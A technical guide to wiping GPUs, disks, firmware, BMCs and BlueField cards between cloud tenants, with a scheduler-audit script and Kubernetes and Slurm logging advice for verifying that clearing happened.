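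| MI300X | Host driver released in May 2024 | ROCm 6.2.4 |

An operator who rents out virtual machines controls the host driver, but the tenant usually installs ROCm. The tenant may therefore have to protect its own processes from each other.

AMD describes the mode as clearing registers, but LeftoverLocals concerns local memory. The mode presumably clears both, since AMD offers it as the remedy for both flaws, but an operator should test this. The mode acts only between processes, so if one process runs work for two tenants, it does not clear anything when the GPU switches from one tenant's work to the other's.

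### How long clearing takes

To clear memory by overwriting it, the GPU has to write every byte at least once. The shortest possible time is therefore the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of memory and a specified bandwidth of 8 TB per second:

288 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 0.036 seconds

The eight GPUs in a server each have their own memory and can clear it at the same time, so the minimum for the whole server is also 36 milliseconds. Clearing will take longer in practice, because a copy engine may not use all of the bandwidth and the driver has to issue the commands. But even at a tenth of full speed, it would take less than half a second.

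This is very different from the figures that once made clearing seem impractical. *EraseMe* (Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani, 2019) cites earlier measurements of 20 to 80 seconds, depending on the machine. The 20-second figure is for an old GeForce GT 640, but the paper gives the amount of memory as 512 MB in one place and 2 GB in another. That works out to somewhere between 25 and 100 MB per second, hundreds of times slower than the card's memory could be written, so the delay must have come mainly from the method of erasing, not from the memory.

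To save time, Fang and colleagues proposed erasing only the memory pages with the most varied contents. In their test on scanned documents, erasing 20% of the memory pages cut the attacker's text-recognition score from 80 to less than 10 out of 100. This works because most of a document is blank paper. Model weights and key-value caches have no obvious equivalent to that blank space, so an operator couldn't safely skip most of their pages. Skipping pages would also save little time on current hardware.

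Resets and restarts take much longer than the theoretical minimum for clearing memory. Wang's proposed driver gives the firmware up to two seconds to clear memory at start-up. This is a time limit, not a measurement, but it is more than 50 times the minimum for a Blackwell Ultra. Liu and colleagues found that restarting a failed GPU program from scratch could take tens of seconds, because the program must set itself up again, reload its data and repeat lost work. Rebooting a large server can take several minutes.

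In the earlier example of a node that changes tenant 20 times a day, clearing the GPUs would take 10 seconds a day at half a second per change. Rebooting the node each time instead, at five minutes per reboot, would make it unavailable for 100 minutes, or about 7% of the day. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to turn off the driver's clearing, but it is still a reason to avoid rebooting when a faster wipe is reliable.

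### What the driver's clearing misses

The scrubber clears memory when a program returns it to the driver. AI software often keeps its memory instead, because requesting it again takes time. PyTorch, for example, keeps the memory of deleted data in its own pool and reuses it for later calculations. Inference servers similarly reuse the blocks of a key-value cache for one user after another. The same process holds the memory throughout, so the driver doesn't clear it.

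If one inference server handles several tenants, the separation between them depends entirely on the server's code. A bug that lets one request read an old memory block would expose another tenant's conversation, even if the driver clears memory correctly. Running a separate server process for each tenant avoids this.

A process can also die without the driver freeing its memory. Liu and colleagues built a system that deliberately preserves this memory on GPUs shared through MPS, where a fault in one process can shut down all the others. For each job, the system starts a standby process outside MPS and maps the same physical memory into both. When the job fails, the standby still has the memory mapped, so the driver doesn't free it. The standby can then continue the job using the weights and intermediate results still in memory.

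In a test on an RTX A6000 running a 14-billion-parameter Qwen language model, the system restored full throughput in 355 milliseconds. This helps a busy service, but it means an operator can't treat the end of a process as proof that its memory is clear. The memory-sharing part of the system runs as ordinary user software and keeps the faulty process's replacement running until the operator terminates it. Before a handover, the operator needs to stop all of the old tenant's processes, including standbys, and check that the driver reports the memory as free.

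The scrubber also does not clear on-chip data, because it overwrites physical addresses in off-chip memory, and registers and local memory have no such addresses. A GPU needs a separate mechanism to clear them, such as AMD's mode.

Clearing the GPU doesn't remove copies in host memory or on disk, and the driver can create more of them. NVIDIA's code has several ways to save GPU memory when a machine suspends, one of which saves it to a file. Servers rarely suspend, but an operator who uses the file method has to delete that file as well.

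### How confidential computing protects GPU data

Relying on the driver to clear GPU memory means trusting the operator's system. Confidential computing is for cases where that system may not be trustworthy, for example because an attacker has taken over the hypervisor, as apparently happened at NHN Cloud. It uses hardware to keep the host from reading or changing a tenant's data while a job runs.

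On the CPU side, the tenant's job runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with the Hopper generation, and its GPU mode works only with one of these CPU technologies.

Gu and colleagues examined NVIDIA's system on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. NVIDIA has published few technical details, so the researchers modified the open parts of the driver to record its activity and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

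The GPU keeps the tenant's data in a compute protected region, a part of its memory that the host can't access. In normal mode, an administrator on the host can read and write GPU memory and control registers directly over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks most of this access. Researchers tested the firewall by reading the H100's 16 MB control area from the host. About 8% of the locations returned a value other than zero or an error in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That 0.02% is 1,042 locations, whose purpose NVIDIA hasn't fully documented.

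The virtual machine and the GPU establish a shared secret when the driver starts and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. An H100 uses 44 of these keys. To send data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. The GPU then copies the data into the protected region and decrypts it there. Results return through the same steps in reverse. The host can read the staging buffer, but it contains only encrypted data.

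Some information still leaks. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the headers of the command queue readable. A hostile host could use the headers to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing can reveal something about a transfer's size. The researchers couldn't fully check how CUDA protects a program's own data and kernels, because CUDA is closed source.

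GPU memory still has to be cleared in confidential mode. A confidential virtual machine's host memory is encrypted, so anything left there is useless without the key. But the GPU has to hold data unencrypted to work on it, and relies on the firewall to keep others out. If the GPU passed to a new tenant without being wiped, the old data would still be readable.

### Signed erase commands and unprotected completion signals

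In confidential mode, a security processor on the GPU called SEC2 takes over the clearing from the copy engines. The driver divides the memory into chunks and writes an erase command for each. It signs the commands with a key reserved for clearing and places them in the staging buffer. SEC2 checks each signature before overwriting the memory with zeros. It signals the driver when it finishes each chunk, and flushes the GPU's caches after the last one.

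The signature stops a hostile host from altering a command, for example by changing the address so that SEC2 erases the wrong memory. But Gu and colleagues found that the driver does not encrypt the commands, so the host can read them, and that nothing protects the completion signals, so the host can change them.

Readable commands are a small leak because they could reveal when a job frees memory and how much, but they contain none of the job's data. The driver already has a second, unused key for clearing memory, and the researchers suggest that NVIDIA may intend to encrypt the commands later.

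The completion signals are the more serious problem. A host could forge one and make the driver treat a chunk as erased when SEC2 hadn't erased it. The driver might then give that memory to another program before it was cleared. Fixing this may be difficult, because SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but can't encrypt, and there are no keys for messages from SEC2 to the driver.

The practical damage is probably limited. Gu and colleagues don't report recovering any data this way. The program that received the uncleared memory would normally run in the same virtual machine, and so belong to the same tenant. The firewall would still stop the host from reading the memory. The flaw matters most where one confidential virtual machine runs jobs for users who shouldn't see each other's data.

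According to the study, SEC2 can reset the GPU, delete all the session keys and wipe the memory before anything outside the GPU can access it. Operators need this kind of wipe for a handover between tenants, because it doesn't rely on the old tenant's driver. But the description comes from NVIDIA's patents, which show what the company designed and not necessarily what every H100 does after a crash or a failed reset.

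### What attestation proves about clearing

Before sending sensitive data to a GPU, a tenant can request an attestation, a signed statement of the GPU's identity and current state. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacturing and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign attestations.

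A program in the tenant's virtual machine first checks the GPU's certificates, using NVIDIA's online service to see whether any have been revoked. It then requests the attestation report, which contains 64 measurements. These are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of components such as firmware and configuration settings. The program compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. If they all match, the tenant can allow the GPU to start accepting work.

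A successful check is good evidence that the GPU is a real NVIDIA device running approved firmware in the expected configuration. The check would fail if an earlier tenant had installed modified firmware, provided that the modification affected something the GPU measures.

Attestation doesn't directly prove that the GPU's memory was erased. The measurements describe the GPU's current state, and neither the measurements nor the version information in the report shows when the last wipe happened or whether it finished. A GPU that skipped a wipe because of a bug could produce the same report as one that completed it.

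The tenant can still infer indirectly that the old data should be gone, if approved firmware always wipes the memory during a reset and the GPU has been reset since the previous job. But both conditions need evidence from outside the attestation report. NVIDIA would have to commit publicly to wiping memory on every reset, and the operator would have to show that the reset happened.

The previous tenant has the most to lose from a failed erasure, but the next tenant normally requests the attestation. NVIDIA could help both by having the firmware count completed wipes and include the count in the signed report. The previous tenant could then note the count before leaving and later ask for proof that it had increased.

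### Attacks on confidential computing since 2025

Much of the recent research has targeted the CPU side. Gu and colleagues cite several 2025 attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, including RMPocalypse, Heracles and BadRAM. For Intel's TDX, they cite TDXploit from 2025 and TELESCOPE from 2026, which uses performance counters on a neighbouring processor core to leak encrypted data.

These attacks matter for GPUs because the confidential virtual machine holds the job's code and data before they reach the GPU. It also holds the keys for the encrypted transfers and runs the program that checks the attestation. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine can therefore get the data without breaking the GPU's own protections.

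Keeping the GPU's firmware up to date is therefore not enough. A tenant who relies on confidential computing should also check the CPU's attestation and refuse to run on a server whose CPU firmware lacks fixes for known attacks.

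## Clearing the rest of the node before reuse

A tenant with administrator rights on a bare-metal server can leave data or malicious code in many places besides the GPUs.

| Part of the node | What a tenant can leave there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Weights, prompts, access keys | Overwriting at the next start, or cutting all power |
| Local disks | Weights, logs, crash dumps | The drive's built-in secure-erase command |
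| Operating system image | Hidden programs, extra accounts | Erasing the disk and installing a trusted image |
| System firmware | Changed settings, startup keys or code | Restoring the settings and reflashing |
| Management controller | Accounts, logs, altered firmware | Deleting accounts and logs, changing passwords, reflashing |
| Programmable network card | An altered operating system, firmware or traffic rules | Reinstalling the card's system and reflashing |
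| Network partitions | Membership of the tenant's network | Removing the membership and replacing any exposed keys |

Reflashing means writing a fresh copy of the firmware to the chip that stores it. Two documented systems automate much of this work. Ironic manages physical servers for OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. NVIDIA's equivalent is the NCX Infra Controller (NICo), whose first stated design principle is "The machine is untrustworthy."

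### Host memory and the operating system

Linux's guarantee of zeroed memory holds only while a trusted kernel is running. A bare-metal tenant starts its own kernel, which can read whatever is already in RAM. RAM keeps its contents while it has power, so a quick restart can leave much of the old data in place.

UEFI, the firmware that starts the server, has a setting to overwrite memory at the next start. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how NICo checks that this setting is on and later restarts the server. The check doesn't prove that the firmware overwrote the memory. Operators who want more assurance can disconnect the server from mains power, which NVIDIA lists as an optional manual step.

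NICo's cleanup report has fields for disks, host memory and InfiniBand (a fast network for clusters), but none for GPU memory. Operators who use NICo therefore still need to wipe the GPUs separately.

NICo and Ironic both boot the server into a small temporary system that erases it, because the old tenant's operating system can't be trusted to do so. The next tenant then gets a fresh image.

### Local disks and cryptographic erase

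*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is NIST's revised guidance on erasing storage, and its final version replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. The July 2025 draft defines three levels of sanitization. "Clear" overwrites every location a user can address, which protects against simple recovery attempts. "Purge" makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but can leave the drive usable. "Destroy" makes recovery equally infeasible and also makes the drive unusable.

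Ordinary overwriting works poorly on the flash drives in modern servers. These drives have more physical storage than they show to the user. In one example from the draft, a drive has 1,024 GB but makes only 900 GB available. Flash drives also move data around to spread wear, so overwriting all the visible space can miss old copies. Repeated overwriting adds very little protection. The drive's own erase commands can reach the hidden areas, but the operator has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly.

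Cryptographic erase is the fastest of these methods. The drive encrypts everything before storing it and erases the data by destroying the key. This typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive is.

Cryptographic erase works only if the drive was encrypting from the beginning and no copy of the key survives, including in backups. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against using it if someone turned on encryption after storing sensitive data. Software encryption needs particular care because it often keeps keys in ordinary files or other places that programs can read.

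According to NIST's announcement, the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* leaves most technical details to outside standards such as IEEE 2883, but gives its own guidance on cryptographic erase because that method applies to all encrypted storage.

NICo formats each section of an NVMe drive with an option that requests cryptographic erase. Where the drive allows it, NICo then deletes the old sections and creates a new one. The operator should check that the drives meet NIST's conditions, because NICo's success report doesn't establish that they do.

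By default, Ironic erases disks in two steps, according to OpenStack's *Node cleaning*. It first destroys the metadata describing each disk's layout, so the server can't restart into the old tenant's system. This takes seconds to minutes, but a specialist might still recover the data. Ironic then erases each disk fully, using the disk's secure-erase command if it has one.

An optional "express" mode uses secure erase on NVMe drives but destroys only the metadata on other disks. This mode is too weak for a handover between tenants if the server has any ordinary hard disks. Another option lets Ironic fall back to overwriting when secure erase isn't available. Operators should leave that option off for flash drives, because overwriting can miss their hidden areas.

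### System firmware

A tenant with administrator rights may be able to change UEFI settings, replace the keys that determine which operating systems can start, or install modified firmware. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* describes how NICo locks these settings before a tenancy and blocks the host's direct connection to the management controller. When the tenant leaves, NICo clears the TPM (a security chip that stores keys) on servers that support this.

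NICo also checks that the firmware is the approved version. If the operator has enabled attestation, which is off by default, NICo compares measurements of the server's startup code with approved values. Reflashing the firmware between tenants is optional and manual.

By default, Ironic's automated cleaning resets the UEFI settings, the startup keys and the management controller's password on HPE servers, but it skips the equivalent resets on servers that Ironic manages through the general Redfish standard. Firmware updates are off by default on both, so a server can pass automated cleaning with a previous tenant's firmware still installed.

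### The management controller and Cloudborne

The baseboard management controller (BMC) runs even when the server is off. It can restart the server, supply a disk to start from and, on some models, read the server's memory. Its software is on its own flash chip. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) points out that reinstalling the server or replacing its disks doesn't change what is on that chip.

In February 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that altered BMC firmware could survive a change of customer in a commercial cloud. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer service and changed one bit in a firmware comment as a harmless marker. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC, then returned the server.

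The researchers then rented more servers until they got the same one back, which they recognized by its serial number. They had chosen a data centre with few servers of that type to make this easier. IBM had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware was still there. The BMC's logs and root password hadn't changed either. Eclypsium named the vulnerability Cloudborne and warned that other providers could have the same problem.

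IBM issued a firmware update and rated the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component*. Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. The higher rating seems more appropriate for a bare-metal cloud, where any customer can rent a server and the BMC has more power over it than the operating system does. The researchers had first told IBM about the flaw in September 2018 and had still seen no sign of a fix on 16 February 2019.

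A version check could easily have missed their change, because they had changed a comment in the latest official firmware, which left the version number the same. Malicious firmware can also report a false version. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant discovered on HPE controllers in 2021, which faked an upgrade and stayed in place. An operator therefore needs to check the firmware with something other than the BMC, such as a separate security chip that measures the firmware before the BMC starts.

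### The computer inside a BlueField network card

NVIDIA's BlueField card combines a network adapter with Arm processors, memory and its own Linux system. It also has its own BMC. The card has three modes, which NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes:

| Mode | Arm processors on a BlueField-3 | Host's access to the card | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive | Trusted | SuperNIC models |
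| DPU mode | Active | Trusted | DPU models |
| Zero-trust mode | Active | Restricted | None |

In DPU mode, all traffic between the server and the network goes through a virtual switch that the Arm processors control. The processors can examine the first packet of a new connection, then set a rule that lets faster hardware handle the connection's remaining packets. Cloud operators use these rules to separate tenants' networks because the rules run outside the operating system that the tenant controls.

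NVIDIA trusts the host in this mode because it expects the server's administrator to work for the data centre, but in a bare-metal cloud the administrator is the tenant. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt explain in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) that the host can use a private link called RShim to reach the Arm processors, restart them and install a complete new system on the card. The tenant can then change the rules that are supposed to contain it.

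A tenant may be able to disable the card's software even without replacing it. By default, an administrator on the host can switch the card from DPU mode to NIC mode, which takes effect after a reset. The card then works as an ordinary network adapter, without any protection that depended on its Arm processors. Operators can block this change.

Malicious software that a tenant installs on the card can remain there after the tenant leaves, even if the operator erases the server's disks and installs a fresh operating system. The next tenant's traffic passes through the card, so the software could copy, redirect or block it. Encryption would hide the contents of the traffic but not its volume or destination.

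Zero-trust mode closes this route by restricting the host. It lets the operator disable RShim, firmware flashing from the host, access to hardware counters, the tracing function and the host's ability to take ownership of a network port. NVIDIA's example command covers all of these except firmware flashing, so an operator should confirm that an attempt to flash the card from the host fails. Only the card's Arm side or a management controller can turn zero-trust mode off.

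Turning on zero-trust mode doesn't remove software that an earlier tenant installed, so any card that a tenant has used in default mode needs a fresh operating system and firmware first. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the operating system and reflashing the firmware between tenants as an extra precaution.

NICo installs the card's operating system and all its firmware when a server first joins the cluster. After that, NVIDIA says cards are automatically reinstalled if their network firmware no longer matches the approved version. A malicious change to the Linux system alone might not trigger this, so the operator should schedule a reinstallation whenever the tenant changes.

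A BlueField-3 in DPU mode can also rebuild itself. According to NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning*, the BMC keeps clean copies of the card's startup and network firmware, and the card can then download its normal system over the network. This process depends on the BMC being trustworthy.

Ironic has limited support for programmable cards. It can treat a card as a "child" of its server and turn the card on or off or restart it. But OpenStack warns that cleaning steps on the card can't use Ironic's normal agent, the program that erases a server's disks, so an operator needs a separate process to clean the card.

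### Network partitions and keys

If a server remains in a tenant's private network after that tenant leaves, the next tenant may be able to reach the previous tenant's other machines.

InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys (P_Keys), which control which machines can communicate with each other. Nanos and colleagues describe two further keys that protect network management. The M_Key stops unauthorized changes to devices, and the SA_Key protects sensitive operations on the network's central register. Tenants should never learn either key. If a tenant might have learned one, the operator has to replace it, because wiping the server won't make the key secret again.

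NICo puts each server's InfiniBand ports in the tenant's partition before the tenancy begins. When the tenant leaves, it resets the InfiniBand devices and delays the handover until cleanup finishes. The operator should also check that the server isn't still in a default partition with every other machine, a mistake that Nanos and colleagues found in a real cloud.

On Ethernet, NICo removes the tenant's settings from the BlueField card, withdraws its routes and reclaims its addresses. NICo reports the release as complete only after the card confirms that it has left all the tenant's networks. That confirmation comes from software on the card, so it is reliable only if the tenant couldn't alter the card.

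### The handover as a sequence of states

A handover is safest when software moves each server through a fixed series of states and prevents it from skipping any. The sequence below combines the steps in Ironic and NICo with the reflashing that both leave mostly to the operator.

| State | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drain | Running jobs finish and no new ones start | No job remains, including suspended jobs |
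| 2. Remove from scheduling | The scheduler marks the node unavailable | No tenant can place a job there |
| 3. Cut network access | The node moves to an isolated management network | Every network card has left the tenant's networks |
| 4. Wipe | A temporary system erases the disks, host memory and GPU memory | Every device reports success |
| 5. Reflash | The operator restores firmware, settings, passwords and the network card's system | All parts run approved software |
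| 6. Verify | Software checks measurements, hardware inventory and the results of earlier steps | Every check passes |
| 7. Return to the pool | The scheduler can use the node again | No unresolved alert remains |
| Quarantine, after any failure | The node stays isolated and unavailable | Someone repairs it and the whole wipe succeeds |

If attestation is on, NICo checks the firmware measurements before it wipes the disks. This order helps because a compromised BMC or network card could interfere with the temporary system that does the wiping. If the measurements have changed, the operator should save the evidence, reflash the node and then wipe it.

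To verify an erase, Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it enough to check that the erase tool finished without errors, unless the organization requires more. Reading back samples of the drive is optional. A clean status report is reasonable evidence for routine handovers, but it wouldn't reveal a drive that returns a success status without erasing everything.

When cleaning fails, Ironic puts the server in a "clean failed" state. If the failure happened during a cleaning step, Ironic also marks the server as under maintenance. After the repair, cleaning restarts from the beginning. Ironic leaves the failed server switched on, because cutting the power could damage it or destroy information about the fault. The old tenant's data may therefore still be in memory, so network isolation is essential. OpenStack allows operators to use the tenant network for cleaning, but for sensitive work they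 should set up a separate one.

In NICo, a failed NVMe erase puts the server in a failure state that keeps it out of the pool. NVIDIA's checklist, however, allows a server with a failed disk erase to return under an "approved exception". For a sensitive pool, the operator should instead remove the drive and destroy it if no other method can erase it.

Operators can also bypass these protections by mistake:

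- Since late 2025, Ironic has accepted custom cleaning lists, called runbooks, but it doesn't check that a runbook erases the disks. If the operator allows a different runbook for each server, the server's owner can choose one that does nothing.
- NICo has a command that deletes a server's record by force. NVIDIA's *Force deleting and rebuilding NICo hosts* warns that this skips all cleanup and may leave the tenant's operating system running.

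Any server that someone has force-deleted should go straight to quarantine.

### Light and full handovers

A full handover after every job would waste a lot of time, so an operator can use a lighter one when the next job has the same tenant and sensitivity tier.

| Part of the node | Light handover | Full handover |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Stop all processes and clear it | Stop all processes and clear it |
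| Host memory | Rely on the kernel to zero it before reuse | Overwrite it during a restart |
| Disks | Delete the job's files or destroy its encryption key | Erase every drive |
| Operating system | Keep it | Install a fresh image |
| Firmware and network cards | Keep them | Reflash and verify them |
| Network | Keep the tenant's partition | Remove the node from the partition |

A light handover is safe only if the job couldn't change the operating system or firmware, so it suits containers that run without administrator rights. Deleting files also gives weak protection on a flash drive. Some drives can encrypt separate areas with different keys, so an operator could give each job its own area and destroy that area's key when the job ends. Chandramouli and Hibbard still prefer erasing the whole drive, because data can end up outside the intended area.

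Ironic chooses a runbook by server, by class of server or from a default for the whole cluster, not by who used the server last. The simplest arrangement is therefore for the job scheduler to do lighter clearing at handovers during a tenancy, and for Ironic or NICo to do the full clearing when the tenancy ends.

| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Clear the memory of eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs | At least 0.036 seconds (calculated) |
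| Erase an encrypted drive by destroying its key | Usually a fraction of a second |
| Destroy disk metadata in Ironic | Seconds to minutes |
| Erase disks fully in Ironic without fast hardware support | Hours or even days |
| Install and configure a SoftLayer server in Eclypsium's test | About 45 minutes |

With self-encrypting drives, the time a full handover takes depends on restarts, firmware updates and installation rather than on the disks. The 45 minutes in Eclypsium's test covered only preparing the server for a new customer, so a handover that also includes reflashing every component could take longer.

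Twenty changes of tenant a day, at 45 minutes each, would take up 15 hours of a server's time, so full handovers on bare metal are practical only when tenants keep their servers for days or longer. For shorter tenancies, a virtual machine that fills the whole server works better. The tenant then can't reach the firmware or the network card's controls, so the operator can reflash on a regular schedule instead of after every tenant, and immediately if there is any sign that a tenant has escaped the virtual machine.

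## Auditing the scheduler's placement records

An operator who has reserved nodes and set up clearing still needs to check whether the cluster followed the rules. A scheduler audit does this by comparing the placement rule with records of where and when each job ran. It needs one row for each job on each node, with the job's name, tenant, sensitivity tier, node, start time and end time. It also needs a list of clearing events, each with a node, start time, end time and result.

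### The two checks

The overlap check requires that no two jobs from different tenants or tiers run on a node at the same time. Jobs A and B overlap if each starts before the other ends:

start(A) < end(B) and start(B) < end(A)

The clearing check applies when consecutive jobs on a node belong to different tenants or tiers. The records must show a successful clearing event that started after the earlier job ended and finished before the later one started. They should also show which kind of clearing took place, since a light handover isn't enough when the tenant or tier changes.

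A suspended job counts as running, and so does a job with no recorded end. Each job needs one row for every node it used. In Kubernetes, the few permitted services that run on every node would constantly trigger the overlap check, so the auditor has to exclude them by name and treat everything else as a job.

### One pass through the sorted events

Comparing every pair of jobs is slow. A node that ran 10,000 jobs has about 50 million pairs. But those jobs produce only 20,000 starts and ends, so it is much faster to sort the events by node and time and go through them once, keeping a list of the jobs that are running. In this Python version, a job's "owner" is its tenant and tier together:

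```python
def audit(events):              # one node's events, in time order
    running, last = {}, None
    clean = wiping = False
    for e in events:
        if e.kind == "job start":
            for job, owner in running.items():
                if owner != e.owner:
                    print("Overlap:", job, e.job)
            if not running and last and last.owner != e.owner and not clean:
                print("Missing clearing:", last.job, e.job)
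            running[e.job] = e.owner
            clean = wiping = False
        elif e.kind == "job end":
            running.pop(e.job)
            last = e
        elif e.kind == "clearing start":
            wiping = not running
        elif e.kind == "clearing end":
            clean = wiping and e.success
```

The variable "wiping" is true only if the node was empty when clearing began and no job has started since, so a wipe that ran alongside a job doesn't count.

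When events have the same timestamp, job ends should come first, then clearing events, then job starts. Otherwise, a job that starts the moment another ends would appear to overlap with it. A job that starts and ends in the same recorded second needs its end moved one second later, or the script would try to remove it before adding it. The log has to reach back to the last job before the audit period, because the script can't check the first job in the log against an earlier one.

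### A worked example

This invented log covers six jobs on two nodes.

| Event | Node | Tenant | Tier | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | g1 | A | Restricted | 08:00 | 10:00 |
| Clearing (succeeded) | g1 | | | 10:05 | 10:55 |
| Job 2 | g1 | B | Restricted | 11:00 | 13:00 |
| Job 3 | g1 | B | Internal | 12:30 | 14:00 |
| Job 4 | g2 | A | Internal | 08:00 | 09:00 |
| Job 5 | g2 | A | Internal | 08:30 | 09:30 |
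| Clearing (failed) | g2 | | | 09:35 | 09:50 |
| Job 6 | g2 | C | Internal | 10:00 | 11:30 |

On g1, tenant B follows tenant A at 11:00. No earlier job is still running and the clearing succeeded, so the script reports nothing. Job 3 starts at 12:30 while Job 2 is still running. Both jobs belong to tenant B, but their tiers differ, so the script reports a 30-minute overlap.

On g2, Jobs 4 and 5 may share the node because they have the same tenant and tier. Tenant C's job starts at 10:00 after a failed clearing, so the script reports a missing clearing between Jobs 5 and 6. An audit that checked only for a clearing event, and not its result, would have passed this handover.

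The script reports only the first job that could have inherited data, but later jobs may be exposed too. If tenant B ran another internal job on g1 at 14:10, the script wouldn't flag it, even though Job 2's restricted data could still be on the node. After any violation, the operator should keep new jobs off the node until a clearing succeeds, and treat every job since the violation as potentially exposed.

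The clearing check can also run before each job. In Slurm, for example, a script on the node can look for the clearing record and stop the job from starting if the record is missing. The audit then checks whether that script is working.

### Placement records in Kubernetes

Users and Kubernetes' own components change the cluster by sending requests to its API server. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the server can log each request's time, sender and, if the operator wants, full contents. Four kinds of request give a pod's history. The creation request identifies its namespace, the scheduler's "binding" request assigns it to a node, the kubelet's status reports give its start and finish times, and the deletion request removes it.

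Kubernetes logs none of this unless the operator supplies an audit policy. It applies the first rule that matches a request and ignores requests that match no rule, as Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* explains. This policy would cover the audit:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
rules:
- level: RequestResponse
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
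  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods", "pods/binding", "pods/status", "nodes"]
- level: Metadata
```

The audit policy lists "pods/binding" and "pods/status" separately because a rule for "pods" doesn't cover them. An operator who logged only "pods" could miss a pod's assignment to a node. The example policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs status reports at the "Metadata" level, which leaves out their contents, including the finish time. Logging "nodes" lets the auditor see when someone changed a node's labels or taints. The full contents of pod requests can include passwords, so the log needs protection.

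A pod created with its node already specified has no binding request, so the auditor should read the node's name from the pod's record. If an administrator deletes a pod by force, the deletion time doesn't show that its containers had stopped, because Kubernetes removes the record without waiting for the node to confirm this.

The log can also lose events. When Kubernetes sends the log to another server rather than a file, it normally holds events in a buffer of 10,000 and drops new ones if the buffer is full. At 200 events per second, the rate in one of Kubernetes' examples, the buffer would fill in 50 seconds if the receiving server stopped. The metric `apiserver_audit_error_total` counts dropped events, and the auditor should check that it didn't rise during the audit period.

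A stricter setting, "blocking-strict", makes the API server reject a request if it can't log the request's arrival. The example policy in the documentation omits arrival events, so an operator who copies it has to re-enable them for this setting to work.

Customers of a managed service may not be able to set the audit policy themselves. According to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*, Google supplies the policy file when it starts a customer's API server. A customer who wants to audit placement there should first check that a test pod's binding and finish time appear in the log.

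Kubernetes' records contain namespaces but not sensitivity tiers, so the auditor needs a table that gives the tenant and tier for each namespace, with the dates they applied. Using today's tier for last month's jobs could hide a violation.

### Placement records in Slurm

Slurm's records are closer to what the audit needs. Its sacct command shows past jobs, and Debian's copy of the manual lists fields for the job's number, account, partition, nodes, end time and security label. Another copy, *sacct(1)*, also lists the start time, state and time spent suspended. If the operator uses security labels that combine tenant and tier, the label alone identifies the job's owner.

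By default, the command shows all users' jobs when run as root, but only the user's own jobs when run from an ordinary account, according to SchedMD. An auditor with an ordinary account could therefore miss violations in other users' jobs without the "--allusers" option, which requests everyone's jobs. The auditor should also add "--duplicates", because Slurm can stop a job and run it again elsewhere under the same number.

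Slurm can keep a second, simpler record of finished jobs. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* lists its fields as the job's name, user, nodes, start time, completion time and exit status. Comparing the two records can reveal lost or edited rows, but Slurm produces both, so neither would include a job that Slurm didn't start.

Repairing the accounting database can introduce false times. Slurm calls a job "runaway" when its record has been orphaned, usually because the database never received notice that the job had ended. If an administrator has Slurm fix these records, it fills in an end time based on when the job started instead of when it stopped. A job that ran for ten hours could appear to have ended as soon as it began, which would hide any overlap with other jobs. The auditor should save the list of runaway jobs before anyone repairs their records and find the real end times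 in the nodes' logs.

Neither scheduler automatically records whether a wipe succeeded. Ironic and NICo keep records of the full handovers they perform, but NVIDIA's driver clears GPU memory without producing an event for each job, so the operator's clearing script has to write one. Slurm's list of node events can't replace that record because it leaves out temporary states such as draining.

### Comparing the log with GPU telemetry

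Jobs started without the scheduler don't appear in its log, but GPU telemetry, the measurements from the GPUs themselves, can reveal them.

NVIDIA's dcgm-exporter collects these measurements from all the GPUs on a Kubernetes node. It gets the list of which pod has which GPU from the kubelet and adds the pod's name and namespace to the measurements. The kubelet tracks which devices it actually gave to each pod, so these labels are a useful check on the API server's log.

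| Scheduler's log | GPU telemetry | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No job on the node | GPU memory in use | A job outside the scheduler, a lost record or a false end time |
| A job on the node | No measurements | Failed telemetry |
| Tenant A's job | Tenant B's pod | A wrong record, or a pod that the log missed |
| A finished job | The same pod still holds memory | Processes that survived the job |

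Suppose telemetry for g2 in the worked example showed 60 GB of GPU memory in use at 12:00. Job 6 ended at 11:30 and no other job was on the node, so the 60 GB needs an explanation. Memory use is a better signal than processor activity here because an idle program can still hold a tenant's data in memory.

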